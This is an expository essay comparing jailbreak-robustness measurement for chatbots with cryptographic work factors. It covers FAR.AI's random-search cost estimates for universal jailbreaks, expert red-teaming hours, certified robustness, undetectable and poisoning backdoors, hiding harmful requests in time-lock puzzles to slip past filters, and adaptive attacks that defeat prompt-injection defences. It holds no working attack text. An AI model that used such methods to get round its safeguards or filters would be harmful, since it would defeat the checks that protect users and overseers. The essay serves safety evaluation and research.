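OpenAI's next flagship had better results. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that four private testing organisations found no jailbreak that both got past the policies and preserved the model's abilities. These testers, too, could see which safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyberattacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. The card doesn't give the hours that the private organisations spent, so their failure can't be expressed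 as a figure such as "more than 500 hours".

### Searching at random

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI used automated search to measure cost. They started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 candidates at random from these combinations, and one experienced tester composed another 500.

Trying all 1,500 candidates on all 360 requests with four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so Timm and colleagues tested in stages. A candidate first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Only candidates that passed both stages were tested on the domain's full set of 72 requests, against the 75 percent threshold.

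| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The difference between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is a factor of 4.8, or 2.3 bits. The tester's experience made a larger difference. On Grok 4.5, one in 16 random candidates was universal, compared with one in 1.3 of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were one in 56 and one in 2.2. The expert reduced the number of candidates needed by 3.6 bits on Grok 4.5 and 4.7 bits on Gemini 3.1 Pro, without tailoring them to either model. The published costs are for random search, so they exclude both the cost of the expert's time and the savings from it.

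### How FAR.AI calculates a price

The average cost is the money spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker may need only one, so they also estimate the expected cost for an attacker who stops at the first success. This attacker works through the candidates in random order:

1. Try the candidate on 8 requests. If it works on fewer than half of them, discard it.
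2. Otherwise, continue to a total of 103 attempts. If it works on at least 75 percent, stop.
3. If it fails, go on to the next candidate.

The short first test screens out weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak with a true success rate of 75 percent passes it 97 percent of the time, while one with a true rate of 10 percent passes about 0.5 percent of the time. The longer test uses 103 attempts because roughly that many are needed to distinguish a success rate of 85 percent from one of 75 percent with reasonable confidence.

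The expected cost is

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (n/u) × r,

where c is the average price of an attempt, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen, n is the number of candidates, u is the number expected to pass both tests, and r is a correction for near-duplicates. The price of an attempt depends on how much text the model reads and writes and on what the developer charges for it.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of candidates pass the screen, and 20 out of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per candidate and works through about 50 candidates. If r is 1.5, the expected cost is about $66. Without the screen, the attacker would average 103 attempts per candidate and pay about $386.

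The correction r measures how much the building blocks of the successful candidates overlap. For ten equally good jailbreaks, r is 1 if they have nothing in common, 5.5 if each pair shares half of its building blocks, and 10 if all ten are identical. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas. But if ten in a thousand candidates succeed, an attacker who draws at random needs the same number of draws on average to find one, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for repairs, because a developer might be able to block all ten versions with a single fix.

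The table gives the estimated cost in dollars for each domain, with and without the screen.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no screen | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 102 | 719 | 307 | 3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 136 | 838 | 393 | 2,800 |
| Explosives | 164 | 925 | 316 | 1,900 |
| Cyber | 206 | 954 | 581 | 6,200 |
| Biological | above 14,200 | above 14,200 | above 14,200 | above 14,200 |

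The screen made universal jailbreaks 5 to 11 times cheaper where the search found them, a reduction of 2.2 to 3.4 bits. The safeguards are the same with and without the screen, so this difference comes entirely from how efficiently the attacker spends money.

Timm and colleagues varied the length of the confirming test from 21 to 441 attempts, and the cost rose roughly in proportion. Someone who only wants usable answers may not care about statistical proof that a jailbreak is universal, and could stop testing much earlier.

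Raising the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60 to 90 percent lowers the estimated cost, partly because the formula then requires only about 25 confirming attempts instead of about 140. A jailbreak that meets a higher threshold should never be cheaper to achieve, so this part of the estimate reflects the testing procedure more than the strength of the safeguards. The models ranked in the same order at every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, and the estimates are more reliable for ranking models than as prices.

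### What "above $14,200" means

When there are no successes to divide by, Timm and colleagues use a statistical bound. If 0.3 percent of all possible candidates were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would contain none only 5 percent of the time. Finding none in such a sample therefore gives 95 percent confidence that the true share is below 0.3 percent. An attacker who draws candidates at random would then need at least about 330 tries on average, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200 or more.

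The bound applies only if the candidates include a universal jailbreak. Otherwise, this search will fail however much is spent. But a sample with no successes is weak evidence that none exists, because a share just below 0.3 percent of more than 100 million combinations would still be around 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

The dollar figure is also rough, because it is the same for every model despite developers' different prices, and the same with or without the screen. On a model where almost nothing passes the screen, screening should reduce the attempts per candidate from 103 to about 8. If $14,200 is the right bound without a screen, the published formula gives only about $1,100 with one.

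The figure is also not a minimum for attackers who search in other ways. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies or use its internals, which were too expensive to run on so many candidates and requests. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

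FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any domain, but the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and in every round of testing for GPT-5.6. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of an expert's time would cost $3,000, about a fifth of FAR.AI's bound for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is inexact because the Institute used different requests and had privileged access to GPT-5.6's safeguards. Still, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, says GPT-5.6 Sol "held", which is true only of the attacks in that test.

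### Costs missing from the price

Timm and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the tools, and say that for anyone else the estimates are useful as comparisons but not as absolute prices. To build the tools, someone had to collect and adapt the building blocks, write the requests, and create an automated judge to identify successful replies, which still missed almost a quarter of them. An attacker who had to do all this would spend far more than $58 on a first jailbreak for Grok 4.5, but the tools would cost less per jailbreak if the attacker used them on many models.

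The price also leaves out any accounts the attacker loses. Testing 330 candidates on 8 requests each sends a model more than 2,600 harmful requests. OpenAI says it may restrict, suspend or ban accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help. For some attackers, replacing banned accounts could cost more than the model's replies.

Dollar figures also go out of date, as they did for DES. If a developer halves the price of a model's replies, FAR.AI's estimate falls by one bit even though the attacker still needs the same number of attempts.

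### Problems with counting hours

Expert time includes the work of adapting an attack to a particular target, which FAR.AI's price leaves out. But expert time is hard to measure well, because each test takes a long time and few people can do it.

The UK AI Security Institute gives a single time for each of the two systems in its main comparison. Finding a jailbreak depends partly on luck, so another attempt by the same expert could have taken much more or less time. If an expert were equally likely to succeed in any minute, however long the search had already lasted, an observed ratio of 40 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 2 to 760, at 90 percent confidence. That is a gain of anywhere from about 1 bit to almost 10. Real searches don't follow this pattern exactly, especially when the expert starts with a publicly known weakness, but two measurements can't establish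 a precise gain.

Testers also differ in skill. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. An hour of work is therefore not a fixed unit, whereas a trial of an AES key is the same for everyone. Having several testers work separately on the same system would at least show how much their times vary.

Testers also carry knowledge from one test to the next. OpenAI uses private testing organisations that have worked on many of its launches, and notes that they don't start from scratch with each new model. They may therefore need much less time than an equally skilled newcomer. This complicates comparisons over the years, because the measured hours will fall if testers improve while a developer's safeguards stay the same. A rise from ten minutes to seven hours may understate how much the safeguards improved if the testers were also getting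 better.

AI systems now also do part of the work. The organisations that tested GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra combined human experts with automated methods. If automation does half of an expert's work, the work factor measured in human hours falls by one bit, even though the safeguards haven't changed. Testers who report expert time therefore need to state what help the expert had and how much computation it used.

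Computation alone would be a poor substitute for expert hours as a measure of robustness. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours on a standard graphics processor) automatically searching for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model solved 10 percent of a set of cybersecurity tasks while the safeguards were running, compared with 83.6 percent with no jailbreak and no blocking. New protections then reduced the 10 percent to zero. Yet the Institute's testers often found universal jailbreaks within hours. At a dollar per GPU-hour, OpenAI's search would have cost more than $700,000, so an outsider who saw only the results of that search might greatly overestimate the cost of an attack.

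GPU-hours have the same problem with changing skill. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of its automated testing, counting the computation used by the target model but not by the models attacking it. OpenAI also says that its newer attack models find more with the same computation. The lower figure for GPT-6 Astra therefore doesn't show that OpenAI tested it less thoroughly than GPT-5.6, or that its safeguards are easier to break.

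## Is a stated work factor a proven minimum or the price of the best known attack?

Testers report the hours and dollars that their best attack on a chatbot took, but somebody else may find an attack that takes less. Nearly every security level in cryptography is also based on the best known attack rather than a proven minimum. For example, nobody has proved that AES-128 has no faster attack than the published one, which takes about 2^126 operations.

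The one-time pad is an exception. It combines each bit of a message with one bit of a random key, and the sender never uses a key bit twice. If an eavesdropper intercepts ten bits, any of the 1,024 possible ten-bit messages could have produced them, each under exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely. Shannon proved in 1949 that no amount of work helps against such a system. But the key has to be as long as everything the sender encrypts, so people nearly always use ciphers with short keys. An attacker with unlimited time can break those, so their security depends on how much work the attacker can do.

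To prove a minimum work factor, a cryptographer would have to show that no possible program can break the system with less work. A general proof would show at least that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) describes two usual ways around this difficulty. A researcher can show that a problem is at least as hard as another that is already believed to be hard, or can prove a minimum that applies only to a restricted kind of attacker. FAR.AI's figure of "above $14,200" is a statistical minimum of the second kind, since it covers only attackers who draw jailbreaks at random from one collection.

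### How a reduction works

Cryptographers mostly rely on reductions, such as Rogaway's method for turning an algorithm that produces forgeries into one that finds hash collisions. The underlying problem is still only assumed to be hard, but many people have tried and failed to solve it.

Garg and colleagues used digital signatures to construct a classifier with a reduction of this kind. A signature is a short string that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Garg and colleagues start with any classifier that has adversarial examples, and assume that every genuine picture arrives with a signature and a public key attached. Their new classifier checks the signature first and flags the picture as tampered with if the check fails. Otherwise it gives the old classifier's label.

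The perturbation budget here limits how many entries of the input may change. An error-correcting code spreads the public key over so many entries that the attacker would exceed the budget by replacing it with another key.

Suppose somebody has a program that finds adversarial examples for this classifier. They can use it to forge signatures:

1. Take somebody else's public key. Draw a picture that the classifier labels correctly, get the key's owner to sign it, and attach the signature and the key.
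2. Give the signed picture to the program, which returns an altered version that the classifier mislabels without flagging.
3. The public key must be the same as before, because changing it would exceed the budget. The picture must be different, because the label depends only on the picture.
4. The altered version therefore contains a valid signature on a picture that the owner never signed, which is a forgery.

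This reduction loses almost nothing, since each successful attack gives one forgery. But Garg and colleagues' game has only one picture. Suppose instead that the attacker sees N signed pictures, each with its own key, and wins by altering any of them. The forger has to attach the target key to one picture and generate keys for the others, without knowing which picture the attacker will alter. The forgery is useful only if the attacker alters the picture with the target key, which happens with probability 1/N.

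If forging a signature takes 2^128 operations, the reduction now proves only that attacking the classifier takes at least about 2^128/N. With a million pictures, that is 108 bits. An attack with 2^108 operations may not exist, but the proof doesn't exclude one, so a defender who wants a guarantee of 128 bits has to use a signature scheme with 148.

The construction is very different from any deployed classifier. All of its protection comes from the signatures, and the original classifier inside is as easy to fool as before. It might suit pictures signed by a trusted camera, but it fits chatbots less well, because their users write their own inputs. Garg and colleagues also have a version, again for a specially constructed task, that always gives a label instead of flagging inputs. Attackers with limited computation almost never fool it, but attackers with unlimited computation can make it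 wrong about half the time, which is no better than guessing between its two labels.

They also proved a converse. If a classifier resists computationally limited attackers better than unlimited ones, and its inputs are easy to generate, then some problems in NP are hard on average. Proving such a gap without assumptions would therefore also prove that P differs from NP, so the proof would be no easier for classifiers than for ciphers.

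Ordinary image classifiers and chatbots have no known reduction to a well-studied problem. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) explains that deciding whether a common type of network has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete. This result concerns only the worst case, while a cipher needs a problem that is hard for almost every key. Nearly every real network could still be easy to attack, and gradient searches often succeed within 100 steps.

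### Proving that no adversarial example exists

If a picture has no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, the defender doesn't need the search for one to be computationally hard. Certified robustness is a proof that a particular picture has none, and is the closest thing classifiers have to the one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computation can break.

The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, make many copies of a picture, add random noise to each, classify them all and take the most common label. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the classifier gives the top label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, the vote can't change for any altered picture within a distance of

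R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable stays below with probability p. (A slightly larger radius is possible if the runner-up's share is known too.) With σ = 0.5, a share of 90 percent gives R = 0.64 and a share of 99 percent gives R = 1.16.

The proof works because a small shift in the picture barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. In the worst case, moving the picture by a distance d reduces the top label's share from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹. In the first example, a shift of 0.5 can reduce the share from 90 percent to no lower than 61 percent, so the label keeps its majority. At a shift of 0.64, the share could fall to 50 percent, so the guarantee ends there.

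Nobody can classify every possible noisy copy, so the defender estimates p from a sample, typically 10,000 or 100,000 copies, and uses a cautious lower bound. The certificate therefore has a small probability, often 0.001, of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.9993, which gives R = 1.6 at σ = 0.5. Using 100,000 copies raises R to 1.9.

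When the vote is unanimous, reducing the error probability from 0.001 to 2^-128 takes only about 13 times as many copies for the same radius. But certification is already slow. *RRISE* (2026) gives a figure of more than 1,500 GPU-hours for certifying 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, using 100,000 copies of each.

Distance here is Euclidean, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels or 1,000 pixels by 8. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, the percentage of images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the given value.

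| Method | Unaltered pictures | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 57–67 | 49 | 37 | 19 |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, 2022 | 60–83 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| Smoothing with adjustable noise, 2025 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 17.0 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 41.0 | – | 22.4 | – |

The 2022 figures come from *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022), which used an image-generating model to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it. Each figure in the first two rows uses the best noise level for its radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in either row. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise for each picture, and all the figures in its row come from one system.

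The last row uses a different method. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network whose scores can't change faster than its input does. If the top score leads the next by a margin m, no change to the input smaller than m/√2 can change the label, so a margin of 0.71 gives a radius of 0.5. Each certificate takes a single run of the network and has no error probability, but at a radius of 1.0 the method certifies far fewer pictures than smoothing does.

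In the (T, ε) notation, a correct certificate holds for any T, as long as the attacker stays within R. Beyond R it gives no guarantee. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone, because for any larger shift some classifier with the same shares would change its label. A real classifier may keep its label under larger shifts, or change it just beyond R. The certificate also guarantees only that the label is stable, so, as Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier that is confidently wrong about a picture can have a certificate for the wrong label.

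Certified radii are small compared with the budgets that researchers use to test classifiers. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels, the usual limit, moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, Sun and colleagues' method certifies 8.8 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, while the top classifier on RobustBench gets 73.7 percent right under the strongest recorded attack. The comparison somewhat understates what the certificate covers, because it also includes large changes to a few pixels, which the usual limit forbids. Still, most of what people believe about robustness at that budget is based on failed attacks.

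Language models are harder to certify. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) notes that normally distributed noise has no clear meaning for words. LipNeXt's method of limiting how fast its scores can change doesn't work either, because attention, which nearly all language models use, has no such limit. SmoothLLM, an early attempt at a certificate against jailbreaks, changes random characters in the prompt and combines the replies. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that success rates fall gradually, and replaced the assumption with a probability of failure estimated from two known attacks. The resulting guarantee depends on future attacks being as fragile as those two.

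### Hard problems that obstruct the defender

In Garg and colleagues' construction, the attacker faces the hard problem. Several other results that use computational hardness place it in the defender's way.

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a robust classifier exists but is hard to find. The data have d dimensions and look almost like random noise, except in a hidden subspace where the two classes are well separated. A simple method quickly learns an accurate classifier that isn't robust. A moderate number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust one, but any learner that works by querying averages over the data, as gradient descent and most other training methods do, needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with d.

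This proof doesn't rely on a conjecture, because it covers only learners of that restricted kind. The task is artificial, and nobody knows whether classifying photographs resembles it. If it does, classifiers will stay vulnerable because robust training takes too much computation, and attacks may still require little computation.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can plant a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key reverse the decision on any application by changing it slightly. Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of construction:

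- One works for any model and assumes only that digital signatures are secure. People who can query the classifier but not inspect it can't find a single input on which the backdoor makes a difference. Even after seeing some altered applications, they can't produce a new one.
- The other withstands inspection of the weights and the training data. It assumes that certain problems about lattices or hidden patterns in random data are hard, and it works only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer.

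The signature-based backdoor has a work factor much like a cipher's. Using it takes almost no work for someone who has the key, but for anyone else it takes as much work as forging a signature. This doesn't make the classifier secure, because ordinary adversarial examples can still fool it. A tester without the key could also measure a high work factor for a classifier that its maker can fool at will.

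If a robust training method allows an undetectable backdoor, some classifier has an adversarial example for every input, yet no efficient test can distinguish it from a robust one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a significant roadblock to certifying a given classifier. Certificates like LipNeXt's avoid the problem, since anyone can check them from the weights, and a picture with an adversarial example inside the radius would not get one. Smoothing the suspect classifier can also neutralise the backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the hidden changes are.

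An attacker who can only tamper with the training data can't install a cryptographic backdoor, which requires control over the weights or the randomness of training. Such a backdoor needs a secret to stay hidden, much as Garg and colleagues needed signatures to make attacks hard. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that mislabelled training examples can't install one. If training on such examples teaches the model to recognise the secret trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the trigger by repeating the training, although examples of the trigger may be difficult to get. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a simple keyed trigger became learnable for attacker and defender together, while a cryptographically hard one stayed at chance for both.

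*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that block harmful prompts before they reach a language model. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. An attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks like part of an innocent prompt. A model that runs for long enough can solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a much faster filter cannot detect the request.

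The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. Other versions by Ball and colleagues also defeat slower filters, but in those the model holds a secret key or has a public key that the attacker uses. They also prove that some harmful outputs can escape any efficient output filter, in a setting where judging harm is difficult. They concede that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way, and no chatbot developer builds a model to solve such puzzles. A milder version of the problem already exists, since the strongest chatbots can read encoded requests that weaker models can't.

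This result gives a minimum only for the defender's work. The filter may have to compute for nearly as long as the model, but the attacker can make the puzzle quickly.

### How quickly estimates fall

Without a proof, a work factor can only fall as people find better attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences from 2024 and 2025 against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. PIGuard, a filter that held up better than most, still failed 71 percent of the time. Human testers in a contest with over 500 participants got past every defence they faced.

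Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against one defence, MetaSecAlign, from 2 percent with a fixed set of attacks to 96 percent. A rate of 2 percent means about 50 attempts per success, or 5.6 bits, so the work factor was already low. The 96 percent doesn't convert into a new work factor, because they deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computation and left attacks that need less of it to future research.

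They do distinguish cryptographic hardness from needing a few days of GPU time, and say that a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours has no true cryptographic security. If each GPU does 4 × 10^14 FLOPs a second, 100 of them do about 2^72 FLOPs in a day. At a dollar per GPU-hour, that costs $2,400, even though 72 bits sounds like a respectable security level.

Estimates of the work needed for factoring, the problem behind RSA, have also fallen, but over decades. In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a challenge from RSA's inventors to factor a 129-digit number, along with an estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored it in 1994 after about eight months of computing, using a much better method than anyone had in 1977.

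RSA commonly uses 2,048-bit numbers today. Standard formulas, which leave out constant factors, estimate that factoring one takes about 2^146 steps with the quadratic sieve, a method from the early 1980s, and 2^117 with the number field sieve, from around 1990. The newer method lowered the estimate by 29 bits in about a decade. The estimate has been steadier since then. NIST rated 2,048-bit RSA at 112 bits in 2005 and kept that rating in its draft of December 2025. The rating assumes an ordinary computer, because a large quantum computer could factor such numbers with far less work.

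Some newer cryptographic schemes have collapsed as suddenly as the twelve defences, including a few that were in public competitions at the time. RSA has declined more slowly, probably in large part because everyone attacks the same problem, so each failure to factor large numbers quickly is evidence that every RSA key is secure. A new chatbot defence is a new problem, and when its developers publish a success rate, often hardly anyone else has tried to break it. RSA users can also respond to a better attack by choosing longer keys, and going from 2,048 to 3,072 bits adds 16 bits of security. A developer whose filter fails usually has to retrain it or design another one.

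## What kind of public testing would make a stated work factor credible?

If a developer announced that breaking its chatbot takes 500 hours of expert work, outsiders would want to know who had tried to break it and how hard they had tried. Cryptographers have the same problem with every new cipher, because they can rarely prove the minimum work needed to break it. They publish the design, keep it unchanged, and let other people attack it for years.

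### The AES contest

NIST announced in January 1997 that it wanted a replacement for DES, and by August 1998 it had 15 candidates from twelve countries, all with public designs. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how NIST chose between them. A first round of analysis left five finalists. In the second round, which closed in May 2000, NIST received 37 papers for a conference and 136 sets of public comments. Some of the best attackers were competitors. Members of the Twofish team, for example, published attacks on weakened versions of three other finalists.

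Nobody reported an attack on any complete finalist. These ciphers repeat a scrambling step, called a round, and the published attacks were on versions with fewer rounds. Rijndael, the eventual winner, has 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on the key length. Its designers described an attack on six rounds. Others extended it to seven and then eight, although the eight-round attack needed the encrypted form of almost every possible block. An attack on nine rounds needed encryptions under the secret key and 255 others, all related to it in a way the attacker chose.

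These attacks put nobody at risk, but they showed how far the attackers had got. One proposal was to rate each cipher by a "safety factor", its total number of rounds divided by the largest number anyone had attacked. RC6, with 15 of its 20 rounds attacked, would score 1.33. NIST looked at the raw counts but declined to rely on a single score. The measure would favor an unfamiliar cipher that few people have studied over a simple one that attracts a lot of analysis. It was also unclear which rounds to count. Attackers had reached 11 of 16 rounds of the finalist MARS, or 21 of 32, depending on how one treated its outer layers.

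Several commenters wanted NIST to add rounds to some finalists for safety. NIST refused, partly because nobody could be sure how the changes would affect the existing analysis. Results from public testing accumulate only if everyone attacks the same version of a system.

### Two designs that failed late

NIST later ran a similar process for algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. It published the first three standards in August 2024, after three rounds of evaluation, and is still looking for more signature schemes. Quantum Computing Report's *NIST advances nine post quantum digital signature candidates to third evaluation round* says the latest round, which ended in May 2026, included 18 months of public cryptanalysis.

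Two candidates were broken in 2022. One was Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 and one of three signature finalists. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Beullens (2022) attacked the smallest version from the previous round and recovered a secret key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop. The attack guesses a vector, checks it in about three and a half hours, and succeeds with one guess in 15. It reduced the estimated work for that version from 2^123 logic gates to 2^61. The smallest finalist version needed about 2^8 times as much work, or a year and a half on the same laptop, which is still far too little for a scheme meant to last decades. At the two higher security levels of the finalist version, the attack lowered the estimate by only 20 bits.

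SIKE, a key-agreement scheme based on an idea from 2011, did worse. Castryck and Decru (2023), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, note that it advanced to NIST's fourth round on 5 July 2022. They posted an attack on it before the end of that month. Breaking the smallest version took about 62 minutes on one processor core, according to a summary that Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, forwarded to NIST's discussion forum. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, gives about 20 hours for the largest version. That is only 4.3 bits more than the smallest, although NIST's categories would put them 128 bits apart.

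Rainbow was 17 years old and SIKE's basic design was 11 when they were broken, so a design's age is weaker evidence of security than it seems. Beullens writes that research on attacking Rainbow had largely settled down after 2008, until NIST's contest gave people a reason to resume it. The effort put into attacks is better evidence, but it is much harder to find out because people seldom publish failed attacks.

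In November 2026 Anthropic shared results from its attempts to attack lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the new cryptographic standards. A panel of cryptographers responded with CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Anthropic's main result is a quantum attack. The number of operations it needs grows much more slowly than for earlier quantum attacks, but it would still need well over 2^1000 against even the smallest versions of the standards. Anthropic also said it had found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and CIRG treats some of the negative results as meaningful evidence of security. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Chatbot developers could report the same about their own safeguards, including the testers' hours,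 which OpenAI left out for GPT-6 Astra.

### A ladder of numbers to factor

RSA has a public test with many levels of difficulty. In 1991 the company founded by RSA's inventors published a list of numbers of increasing size, each the product of two secret primes, with cash prizes for factoring them. The prizes ended long ago, but people still work on the list. Anyone can check a solution with one division.

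The table gives the recent records and two numbers from the list that nobody has publicly factored. The last column uses the standard formula for the number field sieve, the best known method for ordinary computers.

| Number | Length in bits | Factored | Extra work compared with RSA-250, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 829 | 2020 | 0 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | 1.4 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | 2.7 |
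| RSA-1024 | 1,024 | – | 7.6 |
| RSA-2048 | 2,048 | – | 38 |

The formula agrees fairly well with experience. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250, or 1.6 bits more (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*). Sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, Weis (2026) announced the current record in *RSA-896*. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Anthropic's Claude to adapt existing software for graphics processors, and that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the record, attributes this year's results to faster engineering, not new mathematics.

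A record of this kind supplies the constant factor that the formula leaves out. Without it, estimates for a 2,048-bit key differ by several bits. *New RSA number factored* gives 107 bits and NIST gives 112. But *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is about 3.5 × 10^10 times as hard as RSA-896, and multiplying that by the 30 GPU-years spent factoring RSA-896 gives about a trillion GPU-years. Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, says in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that regular records are necessary for updating recommended key sizes.

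A ladder of increasingly hard challenges gives good warning of gradual progress, but it can't warn of a new idea. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately small version of SIKE. A new attack broke that version in under five minutes and each full-sized version within a day. Another case may follow soon. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and have not named the affected systems, so outsiders can't yet tell which published security levels are too high.

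### Standing targets for image classifiers

The nearest thing to a frozen cipher in machine learning is a pair of classifiers that Aleksander Madry's group at MIT invited people to attack, one for the handwritten digits of MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. The group issued the challenge alongside *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). It published the code but kept the weights secret for the first few months, then released them and maintained a public list of the best attacks.

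Both classifiers have held up well under the original rules. Madry and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 89.3 percent on MNIST and 45.8 percent on CIFAR-10. Three years later, AutoAttack reduced these to 88.50 and 44.04 percent. These results are good evidence about the share of pictures that resist small changes, but they provide little evidence about other attacks, since Gilmer and colleagues fooled the same MNIST classifier by drawing a line across the picture.

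RobustBench extends this to many classifiers. Most of their weights can be downloaded, and anyone who finds an attack that does better than AutoAttack on one of them can submit the lower score. To keep AutoAttack's scores meaningful, RobustBench excludes classifiers that give random answers, hide their gradients or run an optimisation procedure on each input. These rules would also exclude some defences that might be worth having. An adaptive attack can lower a classifier's score, but the leaderboard doesn't record how much work the attack took, so attackers have little reason to look for a way to get the same result with less work.

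### Contests against language models

Language model contests have money and many contestants, but the target models aren't available for long. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run public contests since September 2024. Its chief executive recalls in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) that clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models of 2024 within about a day.

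Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a larger contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Over about four weeks in early 2025, participants competed for around $170,000 in prizes, making 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, which is about one in 30, or 4.9 bits, and less than $3 in prize money per success. This average combines attackers of different skill and agents of different robustness, so it isn't a work factor for any agent. Zou and colleagues also found that most of the forbidden behaviours took between 10 and 100 attempts on nearly every agent, or 3.3 to 6.6 bits.

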